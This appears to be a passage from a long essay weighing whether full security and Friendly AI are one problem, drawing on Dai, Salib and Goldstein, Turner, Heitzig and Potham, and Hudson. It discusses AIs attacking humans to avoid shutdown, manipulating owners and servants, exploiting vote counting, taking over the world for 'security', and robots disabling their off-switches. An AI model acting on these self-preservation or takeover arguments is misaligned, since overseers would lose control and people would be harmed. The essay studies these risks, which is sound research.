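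Public blockchains, which are ledgers that strangers maintain together, often use deposits for the same purpose. Anyone may join, so the designers cannot count on a fixed number of loyal participants. On Ethereum, an operator who helps to confirm entries must deposit at least 32 units of the network's currency, and the software destroys some of the deposit if the operator signs contradictory statements. The counting argument reappears with money in place of servers. Confirming a version of the ledger takes the support of two thirds of the deposited money, so if the network confirms two conflicting versions, the owners of at least a third of the money must have signed both or otherwise broken the voting rules, and they stand to lose it. (Software can only punish what its rules describe as a breach, and users of smart contracts have fought over whether certain profitable tricks were breaches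 at all.)

Whether a deposit deters an attack depends on what the attacker values. Let G be the money an attacker would gain, H the damage to everyone else, D the deposit and q the chance of losing it. Let v be the value the attacker places on each dollar of damage. The attack is worthwhile if

G + vH − qD > 0.

Suppose a system has a deposit of $50 million and a 90 per cent chance that an attacker loses it. An attack would earn the attacker $30 million and do $400 million of damage.

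- A thief who is indifferent to the damage has v = 0. The attack is worth 30 − 45, a loss of $15 million, so the thief stays away.
- A hostile government that values each dollar of damage at ten cents adds $40 million to the benefit. It comes out $25 million ahead and attacks.

In this example, deterrence fails if the attacker values a dollar of damage at more than 3.75 cents. Deterring the government would take a deposit of about $78 million. Deterring an attacker who valued the damage at its full cost would take about $478 million, and honest participants would have to post the same amount. No finite deposit deters an attacker who would pay any price to cause the damage.

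Even knowing that attackers want money is not enough. If the thief has also made a bet that pays $20 million when the currency's price falls, the attack yields a profit of $5 million. The designer would have had to know about the bet.

The first reading of Dai's claim, that a defender must understand the attacker's goals, is therefore false in general. Ciphers and Byzantine protocols are counterexamples. It is true of deterrence, which protects most of what people own. Even deterrence doesn't require a full theory of goals, because an upper limit on v and G is enough. But that limit is still a claim about what the attacker wants, and it is much easier to justify for burglars than for a kind of agent nobody has met.

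### An attacker with nothing to lose

A penalty also fails if the attacker already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's will be in this position. Under present law the AI is property, and an owner has every reason to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI that expects to be replaced has nothing more to lose from punishment, so D is zero in the deposit calculation.

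They describe the situation as a game between humans and AIs. To "attack" is to do anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts. To "ignore" is to leave the other side alone. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
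| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored each other. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

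A threat might work if it came with a promise not to delete AIs that obey. Salib and Goldstein model this as a set of basic rights under which humans still exploit the AIs but treat them less badly. Of the 5,000 that humans would have taken, 1,500 goes to AIs that obey. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer their remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But the arrangement fails if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, because no division would then leave the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement in the AIs' treatment reduces the humans' share, so humans would gain by breaking it.

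Their preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies do. Without courts, a buyer who receives the goods does best to keep the money, and a seller who expects this never delivers. A court that makes the buyer pay the price and some costs removes that incentive. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, so an AI that expects a long series of them has those future gains to lose. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, likewise expects AI agents to be not only subject to law but also "consumers of law" who use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete.

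Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields only 5,000. An attack is still the best response to an attack, so peace lasts only while each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein see another use for law here, as a public signal of which outcome to expect.

The benefits of trade must also last. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than humans at everything might hire them. An AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips could pay people to maintain its servers, which would free chips for its search. If it is short of energy instead, humans compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power and accept that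 a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from humans. To preserve the balance of power, they would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private.

Salib and Goldstein say that they need no theory of whether AIs are conscious, because only behaviour matters. But they do need to know something about what the AIs want. If an AI valued humanity's ruin for its own sake at 2,000, a successful attack would be worth 7,000 to it, and peace with trade only 6,000. Many other goals would leave the bargain intact, including an endless interest in prime numbers, as long as the AI cares enough about the future and can use what humans have to sell.

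### Machines built to obey

Hanson's law-abiding robots might obey because they gain from trade or fear punishment, or because someone built them to obey. A reader of his 2009 essay asked why, if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they shouldn't give them other values too.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents with "a strong motivation to obey the law", especially for government work and other high-stakes uses. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it serves, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", such as a robot housekeeper that hides its owner's stolen goods. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read ordinary legal texts, look up changes in the law and reason about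 both with some reliability.

Szabo wanted to leave machines' goals out of the discussion, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues want to use law to change them. They present their proposal as a form of alignment and argue that AI agents will not follow the law by default. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly treats law as a neglected source of help with both deciding what AI systems should do and ensuring that they do it. Law can supply many of the rules that designers would otherwise have to invent, but designers still have to instil a motive to obey them and find out whether they have succeeded. The blogger's point that values are hard to inspect applies to this motive too. So does the lawyer's objection about legislators, since a perfectly law-abiding machine would follow whatever a captured legislature enacted.

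### Not building the adversary

Yudkowsky advised avoiding the contest. Arbital adapts a remark by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to distinguish security against a little brother, against major governments and against superintelligences. It argues that humans can't obtain the last kind, and would find it very hard to know if they had. Even a perfect program would have human users, and human brains are complicated, poorly understood systems with no security guarantees. An adversary as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would probably find a way to manipulate anyone it could communicate with. The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that does not want to hurt people, with walls and locks in case that fails.

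Arbital offers an "Omni Test" for such a design. If the AI would harm people or try to defeat its makers' other safety measures if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful, its makers should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. An AI that behaves only to avoid a penalty or to keep trading fails the test, because an all-powerful AI would have no penalty to fear and could take what it now buys. Arbital also doubts that humans could stay safe by setting AIs against one another. Researchers have worked out formally how two agents could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so superintelligences might cooperate with each other at humanity's expense. That would weaken Hanson's hope that robots would protect human property to protect their own, since they might be able to tell human property from theirs.

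One way to avoid building an adversary is to stop building more capable AI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a law against further escalation of AGI capabilities, with a conservative limit well short of superintelligence. This would be ordinary deterrence, aimed at companies and governments, whose motives are familiar. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on dangerous AIs until alignment improves might be wise, but they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to it.

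Otherwise, engineers have to make capable machines that are not hostile, and researchers disagree about how closely that resembles security work. A critic commenting on an Arbital article separated the worry that people may ask a system to maximise something and regret getting it from the worry that they may train a system for one purpose and get one that pursues another. The critic agreed that designers should assume a maximiser will maximise very well, but thought it far more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training might be a malicious superintelligence, and said the article had not defended that assumption. A defender of the article replied that training usually does produce something other than its target. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans feel no particular loyalty to that aim when they learn of it. A sufficiently advanced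 system with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one, so designers would need a cryptographer's habit of distrusting their own checks.

Ben Pace and Rohin Shah discussed the same question on LessWrong. Shah had suggested that better understanding of AI systems generally helps people build ones that do what they want. Pace replied that understanding can make a system useful without making it secure. He imagined prison staff who watch inmates at work in office block 17. The staff get better work out of them, but inmates who were planning a tunnel dig it from block 18. Similarly, tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning might catch some kinds of bad reasoning while the rest continues where the tools do not reach. Civil engineers treat keeping bridges up as part of building them, but Pace thought that a badly made AI would be like a bridge that searches for its own weak points and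 hides them until it can collapse all at once.

Shah agreed that security is necessary once a powerful adversary exists, but found it strange to plan for one. His first choice was to build systems that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, people could keep the systems from becoming too powerful or decline to build them. He saw securing a hostile machine much more powerful than its makers as the last resort. He accepted that some of the work would still require a security engineer's care. For example, a tool meant to detect hostile reasoning before it develops would need a very low rate of accidental failure, but it would not need to withstand every possible attack, because nothing would yet be trying to defeat it.

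Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's line about niceness to show that Yudkowsky's side did not want to fight a superintelligence either. The two sides disagreed about how easy it is to avoid creating one by accident. Yudkowsky expected AI abilities to grow very fast once machines reached general intelligence, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Shah hoped that early failures would be small enough to learn from, and said he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump in abilities.

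## The case that general security and Friendliness are one problem

Yudkowsky and Shah both hoped that nobody would ever have to defend against a hostile superintelligence. Dai's two cases, however, assume that one already exists outside the defended system and that the defenses are too strong for it to break in by force.

Suppose the owner of the fortress has spent her life building an estate for her grandchildren. The AI sends her a philosophical argument that she ought to give the estate to the AI instead. The argument contains a mistake that neither she nor anyone she asks can find. She opens the gate and signs everything over, believing she has learned something. No one has broken in or forged her signature, and she has no complaint. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai asks whether someone in this position still has "property rights".

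Now suppose that she leaves all her post to a robot servant, so the AI manipulates the servant. The servant still keeps the accounts and sincerely believes that it is loyal, so a lie detector would find nothing wrong. But when two suppliers offer equally good terms, it now picks the one the AI controls.

Dai moved from these cases to his conclusion in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

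1. Securing someone means protecting that person's interests.
2. A capable enough adversary can damage those interests by changing what the person, or the person's machines, are trying to achieve.
3. Full security therefore needs a way to tell subversion from a legitimate change of mind, and any standard for doing so must refer to goals.
4. A standard that worked for every agent under every kind of pressure is what the builders of a Friendly AI would need.
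5. So fully solving security is much the same as solving Friendliness.

### Which interests count

Political scientists have similarly argued about what "national security" covers. *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) defines security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", adapting an older phrase about the absence of threats. This definition covers earthquakes as well as armies, so a building code makes a town more secure even though it does nothing to prevent earthquakes. Anyone using the definition has to specify whose security is at stake and which values it covers.

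On this definition, security protects somebody's interests almost by the meaning of the word, but it can protect very few of them. A burglar alarm company that promises to protect the contents of a house from burglars has kept its promise even if the householder later gives those contents to a cult.

Dai's argument depends on a list that includes everything the owner cares about. Baldwin warned that if security covers all of a state's acquired values, it becomes almost synonymous with national welfare and "virtually useless" for telling one policy objective from another. This is close to Dai's conclusion, though Baldwin didn't mention machines. It suggests that much of the equivalence between security and Friendliness comes from the words "a sufficient level of generality", because a broader definition of security leaves less for Friendliness to add.

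### Getting in through the owner

Few people doubt that an adversary can change what a machine does. Dai pointed out in the thread that even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written to provide security, had flaws that made the systems running them vulnerable.

The owner's case depends on there being a wrong argument that she cannot resist. Experiments on persuasion can help show how common such arguments are, but Dai only needs them to be possible, because he is discussing security against every kind of attack. The owner could protect herself by refusing all messages, but she would then miss good arguments for changing her mind and urgent news, such as a fire in the east wing.

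The argument also doesn't have to come from an enemy. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists both intentional and unintentional manipulation of people by AI. A loyal adviser trying to help the owner plan her will might come up with the same bad argument as the AI outside, and a guard who only looked for hostile senders would let it through.

### Correction and corruption

People often change their goals for good reasons, such as education, so a guard should not treat every change as subversion. It also should not accept every change the owner endorses afterwards, because it would then fail to stop the false argument. The guard needs a standard somewhere between these, and Dai claims that any such standard must mention goals.

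Security engineers already have a partial answer for machines. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *system integrity* as the quality a system has when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner", free from unauthorised manipulation. "Intended function" refers to what somebody wants the machine for, while "unauthorised" refers only to permission. NIST's entry for *integrity* collects more than a dozen definitions. Some refer to "improper" changes to data, many to "unauthorized" ones, and a few require only that the data has not changed.

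Permission is much easier to check than propriety. The owner could tell her servant to accept only software updates that carry her cryptographic signature. This rule would catch an AI that rewrote the servant's code, and nobody would have to know what the owner values. But the AI might only send letters and invoices, which the servant has permission to read. If reading them gradually leads the servant to change sides, every step was authorised. Checking permission also doesn't help if the AI influences the owner herself this way, because she is the one who grants permission and she has granted it.

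*How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from explanation, which would make it hard for a guard to block one and let the other through. To help a listener understand, an expert simplifies, leaves out details and emphasises certain points, and a skilled manipulator uses the same techniques. Requiring the speaker to tell the truth doesn't solve the problem, because the choice and order of true facts can mislead.

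One commenter's numerical example can be put in terms of a gambler who thinks that machine A pays $1 a turn on average and machine B pays $2. In fact A pays 50 cents and B about 67 cents. The gambler overestimates both but plays B, which is the better choice. Somebody then shows the gambler a long, accurate record of B's payouts. The gambler lowers the estimate for B to 67 cents, still believes that A pays $1, and switches to A. Every fact was true and the gambler now understands the machines better, but loses about 17 cents a turn by switching. The commenter would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

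Another commenter borrowed an idea from computer security, where allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than blocking only what is on a banned list. On this view, designers should specify what counts as explaining and forbid the rest. The essay's author thought that explanation could probably be defined but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be. More generally, the author thought such notions are "not fully value agnostic, but don't need full human values to be defined".

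That is a weaker conclusion than Dai's, and the fortress shows the difference. Suppose the owner wrote a letter at forty saying, "If I ever try to give the estate to a machine, assume that I have been deceived." A guard could follow the letter without a theory of goals or any idea why she loves her grandchildren.

The guard would sometimes be wrong. The owner might discover an excellent reason to leave the estate to a machine, perhaps one that could cure a grandchild's illness, and the guard would stop her. To get such cases right for any owner and any argument, the guard would have to know which arguments are wrong. Dai stipulates this in his example, but a real guard would have to work it out, on philosophical questions where the owner's best advisers had already been fooled. A theory of goals therefore seems necessary for the complete generality Dai had in mind, but not for a lot of useful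 protection short of that.

### What a perfect alarm would leave undone

Suppose someone builds the standard anyway and connects it to a lamp on the fortress wall. The lamp turns red whenever anyone inside, human or robot, has been subverted, and it is never wrong. How close is the inventor to building a Friendly AI?

The lamp doesn't prevent anything. It may turn red just as the owner finishes signing, and an owner who is convinced will assume the lamp is broken. Prevention can also work without recognition, as when a bricked-up letterbox keeps out the false argument because it keeps out all arguments, whether or not they are true.

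Even perfect prevention would not achieve anything the owner wants. Suppose she moves into a vault that no object or message can enter or leave. She is perfectly secure, and she keeps all her property and her wish to provide for her grandchildren until she dies, but they receive nothing. Baldwin noted that even the broadest concept of security distinguishes protecting the values one has from acquiring more. He also treated security as one good among many, and compared it to King Midas's gold, which was worth less to Midas the more he had.

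A defender of Dai might answer that the vault is not secure, because it damages the owner's interests by preventing her from helping her grandchildren as she wanted. But this answer takes "secure" to mean getting what one wants, which makes the two problems equivalent by definition.

A better answer is that a vault door is too simple an example, because a guard in an open world has to exercise judgement, and that judgement may require Friendliness. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* uses the term "Friendly AI-complete" for any problem whose solution would amount to building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that every safe design for a superintelligence falls into this class.

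One of the examples, the "nanny AI" proposed by AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is very close to a pure guard. It would have limited superintelligence, and its only job would be to stop people from building more advanced machines until safer ones were ready. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building the nanny could require solving all the same problems as building a Friendly AI. The nanny would presumably have to decide which projects were dangerous and what it was allowed to do to the people running them.

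Another example is an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky argued that its owner could ask it "What should I do?", and that an oracle which answered correctly would amount to a solution to Friendliness. This argument depends on the oracle answering correctly, but an oracle might be safe precisely because it refused such questions. These arguments support Dai's view if complete security requires a guard with wide discretion and superhuman abilities, but they give no reason to think that every guard needs a solution to Friendliness.

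The owner of the fortress is also only one person. Friendliness, as Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described it, concerns humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes converge. Protecting each person's goals from tampering does not produce agreement among them. Suppose three siblings inherit a house and rank the options as follows:

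| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | sell it | let it | live in it |
| **Ben** | let it | live in it | sell it |
| **Cleo** | live in it | sell it | let it |

Ann and Cleo would rather sell the house than let it, Ann and Ben would rather let it than live in it, and Ben and Cleo would rather live in it than sell it. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The lamp stays green because nobody has tampered with any of the three people, but a Friendly AI would still have to help them decide what to do with the house.

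Going from security to Friendliness therefore takes much more than Dai's argument supplies. A solution would have to start with goals worth guarding, pursue those goals as well as guard them, prevent subversion as well as recognise it, and deal fairly with people who disagree.

### A good AI on a bad computer

In the opposite direction, a Friendly AI could presumably do the guarding, but it also needs a secure computer to carry out its decisions. Suppose it runs a city's water supply on a computer that an intruder controls. It finds that one of the mains is contaminated and sends a command to close the valve, but the intruder changes "close" to "open". People then drink contaminated water, even though nobody has altered the AI's goals.

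A commenter in the 2012 thread objected, under the heading "FAI is a security risk not a fix", that a Friendly AI would be "only friendly until a human figures out how to abuse it". Dai had argued that defenders usually lose, and the commenter saw no reason a Friendly AI should be an exception.

Dai replied that a Friendly AI would have some advantages. It could take physical control of its surroundings, and it should be clever enough to find and repair "low level" flaws, such as bugs in its processor or network software. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2023, similarly argues that an aligned AI with exploitable flaws would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix them.

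This works only if the repairs come before the break-in. An intruder who already controls the water company's computer can also control what the AI sees when it inspects its own code. So the reduction holds only if the Friendly AI has had enough time and power to secure itself, and somebody has to protect it by ordinary means until then.

That leaves what Dai called "high level" vulnerabilities, which he found hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness. He referred the commenter to his earlier short story, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, in which the Singularity Institute is a week away from starting an AI that will carry out Yudkowsky's plan and give every human equal weight. A rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build his own AI in time, but he can scan his brain and run it on a computer. He makes a trillion copies of himself and gives each a slightly different experience, in case the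 AI ignores identical copies. The copies are still similar enough to compress into the storage he has. The world's other nine billion or so people would together have only 9 / 1,009 of the total weight, or roughly 0.9 per cent.

Dr. Evil exploits the AI makers' rule for counting people. He does not break into the AI, whose hardware and software work exactly as intended. One reader proposed a version with no villain, in which a scientist who has never heard of the plan copies himself trillions of times so that each copy can test a different hypothesis, and the AI happens to start work before he has merged them again. The effect on everyone else is the same. A single correction would have to deal with both cases, even though a security engineer would call Dr. Evil's an attack and a philosopher would call the scientist's a mistake about who counts.

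The correction is not obvious. The same reader suggested counting every human who *could* exist, so that making copies would gain nothing. Dai answered that this requires a definition that picks out human minds from all possible minds. The designers could choose one typical mind and count everything similar to it, but then their choice would determine the result. They could instead take the average of existing people as typical, but Dr. Evil could shift that average with his copies.

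The story is the best evidence for Dai's view that the two problems overlap, because it describes a breach that nobody could repair without answering an ethical question. But it shows an overlap only at the top level, since the intruder at the water company exploited an ordinary flaw that could be repaired without considering ethics.

Dai concluded from the high-level flaws that nobody should attempt a Friendly AI until its builders had become more intelligent than humans by some safer route. The commenter objected that other people could then do the same and might crack the AI, and compared perfect security to a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of intelligence can build. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also allows that even superintelligent systems might never become robust against attack. They might then constantly exploit one another, deter one another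 with threats, or agree to alter themselves to make such exploitation impossible. In that world, somebody could solve Friendliness without solving security.

### Security by taking over the world

Dai's reply about physical control follows from his description of Friendly AI as an "offensive approach" to security. A power that controls everything can stop anyone from becoming a burglar, instead of relying on a lock that has to resist every burglar who comes. This is attractive if defenders outside cryptography usually lose, as Dai believed.

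Such a plan would need a powerful AI as well as good goals, because a Friendly AI no stronger than a person could not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would have been a more accurate name than "Friendly AI".

Szabo answered that law was already the offensive approach, unless Dai meant something more like the military. The comparison is reasonable, since police go looking for burglars. But police work for a state that citizens can sometimes vote out, while a Friendly AI that had taken over the world would answer to nobody.

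Dai's proposal for physical security illustrates the problem. He suggested that the AI could achieve it by "virtualizing everyone else", that is, by moving people into computer simulations. The commenter objected that this meant copying people's minds and killing them. Dai replied that if the AI concluded that replacing people with software was harmful, it could keep their bodies and connect them to a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. The commenter thought this would still take away people's independence and dignity. Dai later added that he had been assuming the procedure was harmless but wasn't sure, and that he would prefer the AI not to do it if it harmed people.

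Another participant took the firmer position that if an AI really is Friendly, people should approve of its decisions even when they contradict their present beliefs, because its method for answering moral questions is more reliable than theirs. People would have to know from its design that it was Friendly, since they could not judge its behaviour.

Suppose the fortress owner wakes up in a simulation she did not ask for. Under her own security policy, this is about the worst breach imaginable. A Friendly AI solves her security problem only if its judgement about what is good for her replaces her own definition of a breach. People who care about secure property, as Szabo did, usually want the owner to decide what counts as a breach.

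The commenter also worried that spies and kidnappers would pursue the AI's builders for their knowledge. To protect themselves, the builders might install a back door, use it once in an emergency, and then use it more and more. The commenter compared them to the guards in Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment and proposed giving AI to everyone, arguing that nobody can easily take over a room where everyone is armed. This proposal resembles the network of competing systems that Peterson and colleagues later advocated.

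When Szabo called Friendliness infeasible, Dai said that he might well agree, if Szabo meant that a human team was very unlikely to achieve it in time and without unacceptable risk. For that reason he favoured more indirect methods over starting to build a Friendly AI. His claim that the two problems are equivalent is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that people will achieve complete security, since it would be as hard as Friendliness.

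### Two objections without a reply

A commenter objected that Dai's essay followed a pattern that could make any subject depend on any other, and Dai did not reply. His argument only partly fits that pattern. A locksmith can define a good lock without mentioning metallurgy, but nobody can define what it means for a servant to change sides without mentioning what the servant is supposed to do and for whom. The objection is much stronger against the inference from "security refers to goals" to "security and Friendliness are the same problem".

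The commenter on value drift raised the other unanswered objection. They thought the fortress example persuades only people who rank their present values above their later ones. Even people who believe in one true set of values that everybody ought to serve have no special reason to preserve the values they happen to hold now. The commenter also knew many people who did not favor their present values and preferred to keep their options open. Such people could well consider secure property and reliably enforced contracts the most important things to protect.

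For an owner like this, the false argument may not be an attack. Her goals have changed, and her walls serve the new ones as well as they served the old ones. She still has reason to be careful about arguments for signing away the estate, because afterward she would have nothing left with which to pursue whatever she comes to value next. Someone who wants to keep her options open can object to that without knowing what her later goals will be.

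## The middle view: protecting people without knowing their goals

An owner who wants to keep her options open needs protection that works whatever she ends up wanting. Several researchers have tried to define such protection precisely. Their definitions require far less than the complete account of human values that Friendly AI seems to need. If one of these definitions worked, a guard could protect people without first learning their goals.

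### A bakery, a novel and a boat

In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction. It compares a world in which people switch an AI on with one in which they leave it off. For a set of goals S, the AI is non-obstructive if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S.

Here V_P is how well things turn out, by the standard of P, for a person who pursues P with the skill people actually have. The goal is a variable, as in the definition of semantic security, so nobody has to find out which goal in S a particular person has.

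A woman with a year off work might open a bakery, write a novel or sail round the coast. The table shows how well each plan would go, out of 10.

| | Open a bakery | Write a novel | Sail round the coast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI off** | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| **System A** | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5.7 |
| **System B** | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7.3 |

System A does a bakery's accounts and otherwise leaves her alone, so it helps with one goal and harms none. System B handles the bakery's orders and plots safe courses for the boat, but it also sends her messages all day, which would make it harder to write. A designer who looked only at average scores would choose B, but B obstructs her if she is a novelist, because she would score 4 with the machine off and 3 with it on. System A meets the condition because it doesn't obstruct her whichever goal she has. A machine that did nothing would also meet it,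 since the condition forbids harm but does not require help.

B would also pass if its designer left novels out of S. Turner was content to leave out some goals, such as torture, and every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. The designer therefore has to judge which goals deserve protection, although S can be very broad. Comparing a machine with "off" can also mislead. If a hostile AI were about to kill everyone, a machine that killed them a week earlier would hardly count as obstructing anybody when compared with "off" over a whole year.

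V_P also depends on how a person with each goal would behave, and Turner doubted that anyone could work this out in full. He offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about safe AI, not as a design for one.

### Counting what a person can still do

Empowerment is closer to something that a machine can calculate. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent controls its surroundings. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, explain, it is

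max I(actions; later state),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions.

A person in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot wedges two of the doors shut, she has 1 bit. If all four doors lead to the same corridor, she has 0 bits, because which door she picks doesn't affect where she ends up. The calculation does not depend on what is in the rooms, so a library and three broom cupboards count for as much as four libraries.

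Ellis and colleagues used the idea to train an AI model that suggests computer code. Such assistants often write a long block that goes wrong halfway through, which the programmer then has to repair. A programmer typing a few predictable lines exercises very little choice, so the assistant should supply those lines and stop where a real decision begins. To make training examples, the researchers cut human-written programs at random points and kept the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, was above a threshold.

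In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer working on hard problems, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over ordinary training on examples. The assistant had never received feedback about what its users wanted, but it had some information about their goals, because a model that can predict what a programmer will type next has learned a lot about what programmers usually want.

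Empowering one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their work. They tested the effect in small simulated grids, where an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues separate goals. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even for the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. Baldwin's question of whose security is at stake therefore arises even with a measure that doesn't depend on what people want.

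Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out to cover whole populations and to count goals instead of bits of influence. A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised measure from axioms. With the setting they recommend, one person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)².

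C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if she tried, reduced a little for delay, and the sum covers every goal she might have. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has 2 bits, as in the hall with four doors. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at a probability of 1/2 each, gives 1.

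The robot in this scheme never forms a belief about which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how people with each goal would behave. Turner thought nobody could supply such a model in full. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking" about what people can do.

If the scores in the three-goal table are probabilities in tenths, the sums of squares are 0.77 with the AI off, 1.01 with system A and 1.90 with system B. A robot that maximised this measure would choose B, which would leave the novelist worse off. This follows from the axiom that power rises when ability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.

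Heitzig and Potham chose the opposite policy for trade-offs between people. In a simple version, the robot adds up 2^(−power) for everyone and tries to keep the total low. Two people with 1 bit of power each, enough for one free yes-or-no choice, contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses that choice, that person alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. The scheme therefore strongly protects the weakest person, though it doesn't protect that person's least attainable goal.

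A robot can still behave helpfully without knowing people's goals. In the 2025 experiment, a robot in a simulated grid fetched a key, unlocked a door and then moved out of the way in all five training runs, without guessing where the human wanted to go. The 2026 paper derives further behaviours mathematically. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and mind delay only slightly, the robot waits for one confirmation before it acts. It limits the number of options it offers, since people with too many are more likely to pick the wrong one. It also makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan better.

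If the robot can disable a button that would destroy it, it does so for most settings in the model, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It usually leaves a pause button working.

### Machines that accept correction

A *corrigible* AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, so a robot that disables its own destroy button is not fully corrigible. Nate Soares and colleagues set out corrigibility as a research problem in 2015. Most goals give a machine a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of its current goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one.

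Corrigibility is much weaker than Friendliness. Turner's example is an AI that hurts one random person every day but never interferes with anyone who wants to turn it off. This AI is corrigible, and its owners can and should turn it off at once.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word "corrigible" more broadly. In 2017 he described an AI that helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in control of their resources. He thought an AI that cared about its overseer's wishes would do these things without being given a list, since overseers do not want a machine to deceive or disempower them. He also expected a roughly corrigible machine to help its makers correct its remaining faults. If he is right, the machine can start with a few wishes that nearly everyone shares and leave the rest of human values for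 later.

Designers still need a way to give a machine such a goal. Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the machine no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and introduces a way to construct corrigible goals. The method, which Hudson presented at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Corrigibility Transformation*, scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the machine had rejected any update.

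A cleaning robot shows why this could work. The robot earns 10 points for a full day's work and nothing if its owner switches it off in the morning, which happens on half of all days. Leaving the switch alone earns 5 points on average. Disabling the switch takes time worth 1 point but guarantees the other 9, so a robot with the ordinary goal disables it. Under the converted goal, the robot scores its actions as if nobody could switch it off. Leaving the switch alone now scores 10 points and disabling it scores 9, so the robot has no reason to disable it.

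Hudson tested the method in simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. The trained systems accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and they still performed well when nobody intervened. These are small tests, but they count against the idea that a machine must share its owner's values before it will accept the owner's corrections.

Security depends heavily on what "proper" means in Hudson's definition. Designers could count a correction as proper only if it carries the owner's signature, as with the robot servant's software updates, but that rule fails if someone has won over the owner herself.

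### Where a person ends

Another way to protect someone without knowing her goals is to keep other agents from interfering with her body and mind. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) describes a boundary as something that separates the inside of a living system from the outside, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence or a national border.

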